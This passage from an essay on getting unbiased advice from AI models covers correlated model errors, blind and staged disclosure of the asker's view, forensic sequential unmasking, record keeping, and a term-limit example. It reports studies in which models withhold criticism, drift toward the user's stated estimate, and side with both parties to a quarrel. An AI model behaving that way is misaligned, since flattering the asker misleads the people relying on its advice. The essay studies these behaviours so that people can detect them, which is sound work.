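Using models from different developers helps, but only modestly. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, five advisers from one family would be worth 1.6 independent ones, and five from different families 2.1. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05 between same-family and cross-family pairs. Hossain and colleagues found practically no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 for models from the same developer and 0.42 for models from different developers.

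The principal may do better to choose models that behave differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. The pairs whose writing had the least structure in common still shared some failures on separate tests, but their score for shared failure, corrected for chance, was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167).

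Adding weaker models to a panel increases independence but can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small models raised this to 3.8. On general questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves. On safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of judges measures independent information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

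As with a human Delphi panel, the principal should keep the first-round answers and treat their spread as her measure of uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend this too, along with measuring the disagreement between different models. Disagreement is a useful warning. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it was not, and in Barrett and colleagues' study a wider spread tended to go with wrong forecasts, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. A narrow spread is weaker evidence because it does not reveal errors that all the models share. An outlier's reasons are worth reading before anyone asks it to reconsider, as the ransom question showed.

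A human expert can add more than another run of the AI. Five AI answers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.47 independent ones, and a sixth raises this to 1.50. Replacing that sixth answer with one from an equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the AI's would raise the total to 2.47, if the principal gives the AI's average about 60% of the weight and the person 40%. If she weights all six answers equally, the AI gets five-sixths of the weight and the total is only 2.0.

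Human experts have read much of what the models were trained on, so their errors and the models' errors won't be completely unrelated. Kohli estimated that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the estimate for the nine models. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it can't account for mistakes that the same person makes repeatedly, and the same pool of people had supplied the answer key. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, and it depends on the expert writing down an answer before consulting an AI.

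## Revealing the principal's position afterwards and comparing the answers

The most serious objection to blinding is that the AI can get a question wrong because it lacks something the principal knows. The head of IT may have managed three migrations and learned which promises suppliers break. When she leaves her opinion out of the brief, she may also leave out the experience that made it worth hearing. Adding more facts to the brief only partly solves this, because people can't always say what their judgment rests on, and some facts reveal the judgment.

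After getting the AI's blind answer, the principal can reveal her position in two steps. She first shares her evidence and reasons, but not her conclusion, and asks the same question again. She then states her conclusion and asks a third time. If she keeps all three answers, she can see how much each disclosure changed the response.

### What moved the answer

Suppose the principal asks how likely a plan is to succeed. The AI's estimate is 45% when blind, 55% after it reads her reasons, and 75% after she adds that she puts the chance at 80%.

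| Contents of the prompt | AI's estimate | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted brief | 45% | 0.82 | |
| Brief and her reasons | 55% | 1.22 | × 1.5 |
| Brief, her reasons and her 80% | 75% | 3.00 | × 2.5 |

The estimate rose by 30 points. Ten of those points came after facts and arguments that anyone can check. The other 20 came after she revealed only her conclusion, and they need a justification.

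Her 80% may reflect experience that she couldn't put into words. If so, it is evidence, and the AI should move. But by Bayes' rule, the AI should multiply the odds by 2.5 only if she is 2.5 times as likely to give 80% to a plan that will succeed as to an equally well-supported plan that will fail. Her past decisions provide a rough check. If she gave a rating that high to 90% of the plans that succeeded and 75% of those that failed, her rating should multiply the odds by 1.2, which would move the AI from 55% to about 59%. Even that is generous, because some of her past success probably came from reasons she could state, and the AI already had her stated reasons for this plan.

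Without such a record, she should treat 55% as the AI's contribution. Her 80% influenced the AI's 75%, so the 75% isn't independent support for her view. The gap between 55% and 80% is more useful. She can ask the AI which facts keep its estimate low, and consider what she knows that she hasn't told it.

The ten points that followed her reasons need checking too. She chose the reasons, and people who believe in a plan find arguments for it more easily than against it. She or a colleague should therefore list the evidence on both sides before the second stage.

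A model's answers vary from run to run, so the principal should run each stage several times in fresh sessions and compare the medians. She should do this herself, because models sometimes override a blind copy's verdict.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner has to compare the mark from a crime scene with the suspect's print, so she must see that print eventually. But if she sees it too early, she may think she sees its features in a blurred mark that doesn't contain them.

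The FBI made this mistake in 2004, when it wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first examiner reinterpreted five of his seven original points so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because official investigators had criticised this circular reasoning.

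*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed an order for showing information to DNA analysts. The analyst first interprets the crime scene sample, estimates how many people contributed to it and writes down which genetic markers would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA was expected in the sample, such as the victim, calculates how common the remaining profile is in the population, and looks at the suspects' profiles last. A separate case manager handles the case background, so the analyst never learns about a confession or a criminal record.

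This procedure let analysts change their first interpretation as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. They pointed out that documenting a change doesn't prevent bias and only makes it easier to see. A laboratory could limit the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have examiners record their initial confidence. If an examiner later wants to change something she had been sure of, a colleague who hasn't seen the suspect's print could review the change.

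The principal can use this last idea by asking the AI how sure it is of each main point in its blind answer. Suppose it was nearly certain that Northgate's record of data losses was a serious problem, but drops the point after learning that she favours Northgate. She can give a fresh copy of the AI the same facts, without telling it her conclusion, and ask whether the point still holds.

Ulery and colleagues show how common such changes are. They gave 170 working examiners 22 pairs of prints each, and their software displayed the crime-scene print alone until the examiner had marked its features. Examiners added or deleted features in 90.3% of the cases where they then declared a match. Many of the later judgments were better than the first ones. When examiners had first rated a print good enough only to rule people out and then saw a print from the same finger, they correctly declared a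 match in 26% of cases.

The experiment produced one false match, in which the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. A single case can't establish a pattern, but without the earlier markup nobody could have noticed this. A change after disclosure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not in itself a sign of error.

The reasoning for a fixed order is stronger than the evidence that it reduces mistakes. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so nobody could tell whether the new procedure helped. Another commentator noted that several of the studies Krane and colleagues cited had tested students instead of practising examiners.

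*Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) describes a later experiment that found no benefit from delaying irrelevant information. In it, 308 laypeople used a standard scoring tool to judge the risk that a fictitious offender would reoffend. Some also received irrelevant information about the case, which biased their final judgments equally whether they received it before or after using the tool. Critics objected that the full method excludes irrelevant information instead of delaying it, and that participants had learned the correct score before giving their final judgment, which doesn't happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychologists who assess offenders often have to decide for themselves what is relevant.

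Both sides may be right about forensic psychology, but the result is a reason not to rely only on the AI's last answer. An opinion the AI hears later can still influence it, even if it first answered blind. Staged disclosure helps because it produces earlier answers that the opinion couldn't have affected, so the principal has to keep and use them.

The order in which the principal reveals information also matters in the second stage. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the forensic method, in which experts start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. The principal could first give the AI her figures on past migrations, then what other customers told her, and then her own impressions of the suppliers' staff.

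### Why the principal should write first

The principal also needs to settle on her own estimate before she sees the AI's. If she reads its 45% first, she may say 60% when she would have said 80% by herself. The two estimates will then no longer be independent, and she will no longer have her original position to reveal in the third stage.

Experiments on advice usually have three steps, in which a person makes a judgment, sees the advice and makes a final judgment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor system and uses the difference between the two judgments to measure how far people rely on an AI. A common measure is the weight of advice:

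weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's estimate after making their own moved about halfway toward it on average (a weight of 0.51), and its influence was stronger under time pressure. The same formula can measure how far an AI moves toward a person's estimate. In the worked example, the AI moved 20 of the 25 points between its second answer and the principal's 80%, a weight of 0.8.

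People can follow a machine's output even when it is meaningless. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought two faces looked more alike when told that software had scored them as similar, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. Advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to give a judgment 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. When they had advice and were paid for accuracy, they still declined only 7% of the time. A principal who writes her answer before seeing the AI's can record that she doesn't know, before the advice might discourage her from saying so.

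Writing first can also make the advice more useful. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Those without help got 33% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. Those who could first answer alone and then consult it got 67%, and they asked it about twice as many questions. However, the researchers had prepared ChatGPT's answers in advance and all were correct, so people who consulted it more were bound to benefit. The experiment can't show whether writing first helps people reject bad advice.

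Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested specialists with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's opinion together with the X-ray, and eight had to enter their own diagnosis before seeing it.

| | AI's opinion shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
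|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

Participants who wrote down their own diagnosis first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer to do the task. But they changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those on which the AI disagreed with them. The AI was right 94% of the time, so they would have done better by following it more often. With 19 participants, the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

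Research on lung scans is slightly more favourable to writing an answer before seeing the AI's. In two studies covered by *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, likewise reports that seeing the AI's result from the start saves time with minimal loss of performance. That may be worthwhile in a busy clinic, but a principal making one large decision can take the extra minutes to answer first.

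The main danger of writing down an answer first is that the principal will be too reluctant to change it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed. The principal will probably find it easier to revise a probability than a verdict. She can also write down in advance what would change her mind, such as evidence that Northgate had lost another customer's data.

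### How far an opinion should move the AI

The principal's track record limits how far the AI should move, but she may not have a track record. BASIL, Atwell and Heydari's framework, instead checks a model's answer against its other answers. It covers questions with no certain answer, such as how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral and whether a custom is acceptable in a particular country.

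The first check compares three versions of a question. One contains no opinion, one says that a person with a common first name believes in a certain outcome, and one says "I believe" in it. A model's answer can reasonably shift a little in the second version. If it shifts further in the third, the extra shift is due to the opinion being the user's. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds, the scale Christian and Mazor used to measure bias in the disputes.

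| | Shift toward a third person's opinion | Further shift when the user holds it | Total shift | What a 50% estimate would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |

The published parts don't always add up to the total. GPT-4o mini moved mostly because somebody held the opinion, while the tiny Llama model moved only because the user held it. In the worked example, the step from 55% to 75% is a shift of 0.90, which is larger than the average shift for any of these models except Llama. The principal can find out which kind of shift it is by rerunning the third stage with "a colleague puts the chance at 80%".

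The second check uses Bayes' rule. Atwell and Heydari have a model estimate how likely an outcome is, and how likely a certain piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome. From these three numbers they calculate what the model's estimate should be once it has the evidence. For example, suppose a model gives a plan a 40% chance of working, and gives a successful test a 60% chance if the plan is going to work and a 30% chance if it isn't. After a successful test, its estimate for the plan should be 57%. If the estimate is 65%, and rises to 72% once the user has endorsed the plan, the endorsement has moved it further from 57%. If the estimate is 48% and rises to 55%, the endorsement has moved it closer, but only by luck.

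Both things happened often. When GPT-4o mini had already overreacted to the evidence and the user's view pushed it further, its typical error grew by about 10 percentage points, and it shrank by about as much when the model had underreacted. Across all questions the error barely changed, so a model that merely drifts toward the user's view can look harmless on average.

This calculation gives the principal's opinion no weight, which is too strict if she is an expert. She can adapt it by asking the AI, in a separate session, how often someone with her experience would give an 80% chance of success to a plan that goes on to succeed, and how often to one that goes on to fail. If it answers 50% and 30%, learning her opinion should raise its estimate from 55% to 67%. An informed answer of 75% is then eight points too high by the AI's own figures. But those figures may be poor guesses, and Atwell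 and Heydari tested only small or older models, so a real track record is better evidence when she has one.

### Criticism that disappears from the informed answer

Many questions call for a judgment in words instead of a probability. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared blind and informed answers of this kind, using 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 that defended unpopular opinions. To get an independent judgment, they used five differently worded prompts to ask each of seven models to comment on "the narrator" of a post, and took the majority verdict. They then sent the same post as if the user had written it.

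When a model had judged that the narrator of a conflict was in the wrong, it often didn't tell the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of these criticisms and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%, with the other five models in between. Models much more rarely told the user they were in the wrong after judging that the narrator wasn't. Llama did this in 4.0% of cases and Claude in none, so random variation can't explain the difference.

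Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The first prompt asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, and a model may leave out criticism that nobody asked for. The principal should ask exactly the same question at every stage, or she won't know whether her disclosure or the new wording changed the answer.

Li and colleagues' second comparison avoids this problem, because the user had written the post in both conditions and only a line about the user's recent mood differed. A line saying that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld criticisms by 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points, and even joy raised it by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the mood.

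With the unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed rarely switched to full agreement. They more often stopped taking a position, especially when the user was upset, for example by discussing a broader and less controversial theme instead. All seven models date from before 2026, but this behaviour is worth watching for in newer ones, because an evasive answer is easy to mistake for a balanced one. If the blind answer warned that a plan would probably fail and the informed answer says that "much depends on execution", the principal should record that as a change. If she had asked only once, with her opinion in the prompt, she wouldn't have known that the model had given a warning when it didn't know her view.

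### Asking until the answer is favourable

Blind answers can still mislead if the principal chooses which of them count. Suppose the AI objects to her plan. She decides that it misunderstood the brief, rewords a sentence and tries again, and it approves on the fifth attempt. She would have stopped earlier if it had approved earlier, so she was selecting for approval, even if she honestly believes that the last brief was the clearest.

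The selective adviser in the first section endorses 30% of unsound plans. If five tries are independent, the chance that the adviser endorses an unsound plan at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one endorsement of an unsound plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

The adviser endorses a sound plan 80% of the time, so such a plan is almost certain to get at least one endorsement in five tries. If a board starts at even odds and hears only that the AI approved, it should be about 55% confident that the plan is sound. Approval from a single planned consultation would have justified 73%. If the board knew that the approval had followed four objections, its confidence should be under 2%.

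These figures assume independent tries, but runs of the same model share many errors. Suppose the model approves a fifth of unsound plans every time, because it always misses their flaw, and approves each of the others in one run out of eight. It approves 30% of unsound plans on a single try, but the chance of at least one approval in five tries is 59%. Rewording the brief or switching to another model makes the tries more independent, which brings the chance of at least one approval closer to 83%.

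The principal can correct for this by counting every answer, and she need not limit herself to asking once. If she decides in advance to run the question five times and follow the majority, the selective adviser will approve 94% of sound plans and 16% of unsound ones, as long as the runs are independent. A majority in favour then justifies 85% confidence that the plan is sound. The five answers can therefore be more informative than a single consultation if she reports them all, but much less informative if she reports only some. Correlated errors reduce the gain, but they don't justify dropping the objections.

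Staged disclosure gives the principal more ways to select among answers. She could keep adding reasons until the second answer satisfies her, or quote only the answer that suits her.

### Fixing the runs and keeping the record

She can prevent most of this by settling the procedure before she sees any answer:

1. Write down the brief, the models, the number of runs at each stage and the rule for combining them, such as the median of five. Li and colleagues did much the same when they took a majority over five set prompts.
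2. Divide the position she has already recorded into the evidence and reasons for the second stage and the conclusion for the third.
3. Save every reply with a time stamp, including the unfavourable ones.
4. Repeat a run only for a technical fault, such as an empty reply, and keep the faulty one as well.
5. If an important new fact turns up, start a new series with the same number of runs and keep the old one.

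The comparison depends on the order of events. The time stamps show that the blind answers came before the disclosure, and that the principal wrote down her estimate before she read those answers.

Somebody other than the principal should hold the record, since she has the most to gain from losing part of it. A junior employee whose promotion depends on her would be a poor choice. The record-holder can act like the case manager in a DNA laboratory, releasing the blind answers only after the principal hands over her estimate. The record-holder also decides whether a run was faulty, preferably before reading its answer.

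A principal who works alone can email each file to a friend or an accountant as she creates it. That makes the record harder to change later, but she could still have tried the question privately beforehand and used the results to write a brief that gets the answer she wants. A firm can reduce this risk by sending all consultations through one account that logs every prompt, and by asking the principal to declare any earlier attempts.

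## Questions of value, where no answer key exists

A firm that keeps its record can check a year later whether Northgate finished the move on time. Some decisions can't be checked this way. Suppose a president near the end of her second term, the last her constitution allows, asks an AI whether her country should lift the limit. If she stays and the economy grows, people who thought it wrong for her to stay will still think so, and they may be right. Asking advisers separately and privately can show what they think when nobody is influencing them, but it can't show whether they are right.

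### Which parts of the question have answers

Part of the president's question is factual. She fears that her successor will drop a half-finished health reform. Her critics fear that a president who can stay will weaken the courts until nobody can remove her. Suppose a panel that doesn't know who is asking estimates that lifting the limit would raise the reform's chance of surviving from 50% to 70%, and the chance of an entrenched government from 5% to 15%. If only these two effects matter, lifting the limit is worthwhile when:

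0.20 × harm of losing the reform > 0.10 × harm of entrenchment

So she should lift it only if she considers entrenchment less than twice as bad as losing the reform. The percentages are forecasts, and the organisers can test the forecasters with seed questions about other countries. No such test can establish how bad entrenchment is compared with a lost reform.

Better forecasts can still settle some disputes. If lifting the limit raised the risk of entrenchment by only 2 points, anyone who considered entrenchment less than ten times as bad would find the change worthwhile, so people with quite different values might agree. But someone who thinks a president should never change the rules for her own benefit, whatever the results, will reject the whole calculation.

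### Dalkey's tests for value judgments

Organisations were already using Delphi for questions of value when Dalkey wrote his 1969 memorandum. Typically, people listed an organisation's objectives and divided 100 points among them. Dalkey thought the procedure workable because people were willing to do it, but he found its validity much less clear. He noted that most people saw no clear sense in which a value judgment could be accurate. Yet executives who have drawn up objectives for their firm would hardly accept that any other list is just as good, so they seem to presume that theirs is in some sense correct.

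If there is a correct answer, the group's median is at least as likely to be correct as the answers of half its members. Dalkey proposed three tests of the assumption that a correct answer exists. The answers should form a reasonable distribution, not a flat or U-shaped one. They should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar judgments and move in the same direction. A panel in which half the members give individual liberty 20 points and half give it 80 would fail the first test, and its median would be 50, which nobody on the panel supports.

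Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, asked two groups of UCLA students to list and rate what matters in higher education and for quality of life. The ratings generally had a single peak, correlated highly between groups, and converged about as much as factual estimates do. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi was suitable for values as well as facts.

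That conclusion goes too far if "suitable" means likely to produce correct answers, because a widely shared prejudice would pass all three tests. Even on factual questions, Dalkey's participants moved toward the median much more strongly than toward the truth. Students at one university have a lot in common, so agreement between students and pensioners would have been more impressive. Dalkey noted in 1969 that people hardly converge when they are only reporting personal feelings. An organiser should therefore say whether she is asking what people want or what they think the institution ought to do.

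### The policy Delphi

Turoff (1975), in *The Policy Delphi*, described a version of the Delphi method that does not seek consensus. He had introduced it in 1969 for issues that, in his view, have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". It is meant to produce the strongest opposing positions for the person or committee that has to decide.

The organisers recruit between 10 and 50 people who represent the interests involved, and take them through six steps:

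1. Formulate the issue.
2. List the options.
3. Have everyone take an initial position, to see where they disagree.
4. Collect the assumptions and facts behind those positions.
5. Have the panel evaluate these reasons.
6. Have the panel evaluate the options again.

This would take about five rounds. Most organisers need only three or four because they prepare the obvious issues and a first list of options themselves. Panellists rate how desirable and feasible each option is, how important each argument is, and how confident they are that the argument is true. The scales have four points and no neutral middle, but panellists may answer "no judgment".

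Rating each argument separately for importance and for confidence that it is true helps show whether a panel disagrees about facts or values. Suppose the president's supporters and opponents both consider it very important that the courts stay independent, but only her supporters are confident that the courts would. The two sides disagree about facts, and evidence may help. If both sides are confident that the courts would stay independent, but only one side thinks this matters much, they disagree about values.

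The organisers can also measure how far subgroups differ by adding up the gaps between each pair of subgroups' average ratings. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 (very desirable) to 4 (very undesirable), ministers give lifting the limit an average of 1.4, mayors 2.0 and judges 3.2. The gaps are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, for a total of 3.6. An overall average of 2.2 would look like mild approval and hide the judges' opposition.

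Turoff wanted stricter anonymity than in an ordinary Delphi, so that even the organisers could not tell who had sent which answers. This makes sense when an opinion could end a career, but it prevents the later audit that would answer Sackman's complaint about accountability.

Turoff observed that people with strong views often assume in the second round that their opponents haven't understood the problem. They realise only in the third round that the other side also thinks it has a case, and then they start to argue carefully. Some panels begin in agreement and end in disagreement, and he considered this a legitimate result. He also warned that dissenters drop out if the organisers don't explore their views, leaving an "artificial" consensus. His examples, such as a 1970 exercise on civil defence, show that people will do the work, but not that the resulting decisions are better.

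Someone consulting an AI can ask separate sessions to argue for each option, then have fresh sessions rate the arguments. Each arguing session has an assigned side, so it doesn't need to guess which option the person prefers.

### What can be measured instead of accuracy

Agreement between separate panels shows that a judgment doesn't depend on who served on the panel. It can't rule out a bias that all the panels share, and AI models may have many biases in common. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows the principal that her choice of adviser may have determined the verdict.

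A second measure is whether the verdict stays the same when the parties change places. Yang and colleagues tested this in their study of sycophancy with 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one quarrel from both sides, and counted how often a model told both narrators that they were not at fault. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because favouring both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgments. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, so a model can reasonably clear both narrators in a few cases, but a high rate suggests that it sides with whoever is asking. A low rate is less informative, because a model that always favoured landlords over tenants would also pass the test.

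In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) showed how far these measures can diverge. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged best. They also gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples in the prompt.

| | Original model | After training | With four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
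| Verdict changed when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chose the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the effect of the order, but the model sided with both narrators nearly as often as before and became slightly worse at fables. The four examples improved the first two measures but made the model far more likely to accept the user's description of the problem. A principal who checked only one of these measures could easily choose the wrong model.

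A model that holds its position under pressure isn't necessarily right either. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, recorded eight models' positions on 78 moral dilemmas, using a seven-point scale, then showed each model an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance. When it was at least four points away, they moved only 7% to 24%. Argument quality explained little of this difference, so the models were resisting distant views largely because they were distant, even though a distant view can be correct. The pattern mostly disappeared on factual questions, but Wang and Koch tested only 17 of those.

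The third substitute for accuracy is the quality of the reasons, which is easy to confuse with how impressive they sound. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), adults who didn't know who had written a set of moral evaluations rated GPT-4's above other people's on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people with or without an argument. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a model for good arguments, it learned to write "must" and "should" more often and to make fewer concessions, but its judgments did not improve.

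The principal can still check whether an argument's factual premises are true, whether it ignores an obvious consideration, and whether the adviser would accept the same reason if the parties were reversed. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a method that scores how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the relevant considerations, compared with ethicists. This is more demanding than counting acceptable verdicts, but it still measures agreement with a chosen group of people. Holding models strictly to a single ethical framework doesn't solve the problem. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), doing so lowered their accuracy on labelled moral questions by 7 percentage points.

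### Should moral advice be blind?

The main argument for blind moral advice is that an AI can't tailor its justification to a conclusion it hasn't seen. This matters more for values than for facts. If an adviser falsely claims that Northgate has never lost data, somebody can find out. But an adviser who knows which answer the president wants can support it just by shifting the emphasis among continuity, the voters' freedom to choose and regular changes of power. These are all genuine considerations, so every sentence will still be defensible. In Christian and Mazor's disputes, labelling one account "my side" was enough to change the verdict.

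Blinding only protects the principal from hearing her own view repeated. A blind answer can still be consistently wrong. It may reflect values the model learned in training, in which case it will be the same in every run, even if the parties swap positions.

Another objection is that what someone ought to do often depends on who they are. If a company's accounts are false, its auditor, its lawyer and a journalist have different duties, so leaving the role out of the brief changes the question. The principal can usually solve this by describing the role in the third person ("An auditor has found…"), which includes the duty without revealing that the auditor is asking. She should include promises and family ties in the same way.

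Philosophers have long tried to define an impartial point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* names Adam Smith's impartial spectator, Kant's categorical imperative and Rousseau's general will as leading examples. John Rawls's 1951 *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* gave more practical conditions. A judge must not gain personally from the decision or face punishment for it. The judge must also have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. A good brief should likewise remove the judge's stake in the outcome while preserving the judge's knowledge of the case.

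Rawls also explained how to choose judges without an answer key. He selected them for ordinary intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness and sympathy with the interests at stake, and not for their verdicts, because he wanted to use those verdicts to test moral principles. A principal can likewise ask whether an AI got the facts right and considered both sides before asking whether she likes its conclusion. Sympathy is harder to assess. Rawls expected judges to know some of the interests from their own lives and to imagine the rest, while an AI can at most imagine all of them.

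### Taking an AI's word for it

Even when moral advice is excellent, it is an open question whether the principal should simply adopt it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map gives directions, and asked why relying on it seems wrong. He distinguished three kinds of deference. First, the president might defer on a fact that matters morally, such as whether the courts would stay independent. Second, she might ask what her own commitment to democracy implies. Third, she might ask whether the voters' freedom matters more than regular changes of power, and adopt the answer as a new value. Howell found the first kind unproblematic and the third the most troubling. He accepted that deferring could still be right, but thought it showed that the person lacked something. The president stops deferring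 if she comes to see the reasons for herself.

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to someone who judges better. The argument is strong when such an expert is available, but the president first has to recognise one, and checking an adviser's moral record seems to require already knowing the right answers. Howell replies that someone can test an adviser on questions she can judge and then rely on that adviser for others. This would expose a very bad adviser, but most advisers will pass the easy cases, and the president needs help with a hard one.

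*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead explains the unease as the ordinary reluctance to defer to someone who is no better placed to know. On that account, a president who has no evidence that the AI judges moral questions better than she does should treat its view as one more opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that, even on expert subjects, an AI's output should be one reason among others and should not replace a person's own judgment.

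### The term-limit brief

The president's first draft might read:

> I'm in the last year of my second term, and the constitution bars a third. Our health reform needs four more years, and my likely successor would scrap it. Most voters want me to stay. Should we lift the limit?

A version that omits who would benefit could read:

> A country's constitution limits presidents to two four-year terms. Parliament is considering an amendment to remove the limit. Supporters say that voters should be free to keep a president they like and that long reforms need continuity. Opponents say that regular changes of power protect courts and elections from a president who controls appointments. Give the strongest case for each side, then your own view. Which fact or value does your view depend on most?

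The second version gives the AI no one to please, but it omits one of the strongest objections, that the person seeking the change would be the first to gain from it. An AI might support the amendment as a general rule and still oppose it in the president's case, and she could then quote its approval as if it covered her.

She therefore needs two more versions, each in a fresh session. One adds that the amendment would let the sitting president, whose party proposed it, run again next year. The other adds that it would take effect only after the sitting president leaves office. Neither reveals that the president is asking, and the AI will probably assume its user is a student or a journalist.

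If the AI opposes only the version that benefits the sitting president, it objects to the conflict of interest, not to longer terms, and she could meet that objection by excluding herself from the amendment. If it supports all three versions, she should test whether it simply shares her politics. The case for term limits shouldn't depend on whether the AI likes the policy, so she can add the health reform to the version that benefits the sitting president, then run it again with a president who wants to stay in office to abolish that reform.

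Finally, she can reveal that she is the president and wants to stay. The AI already knows that the sitting president would benefit, so learning that she is the user gives it little reason to drop an objection. If it does drop one, she should trust the earlier answer. Parliament should see the answers to every version of the question, because an AI that approved the version that left her out has not approved a third term for her.
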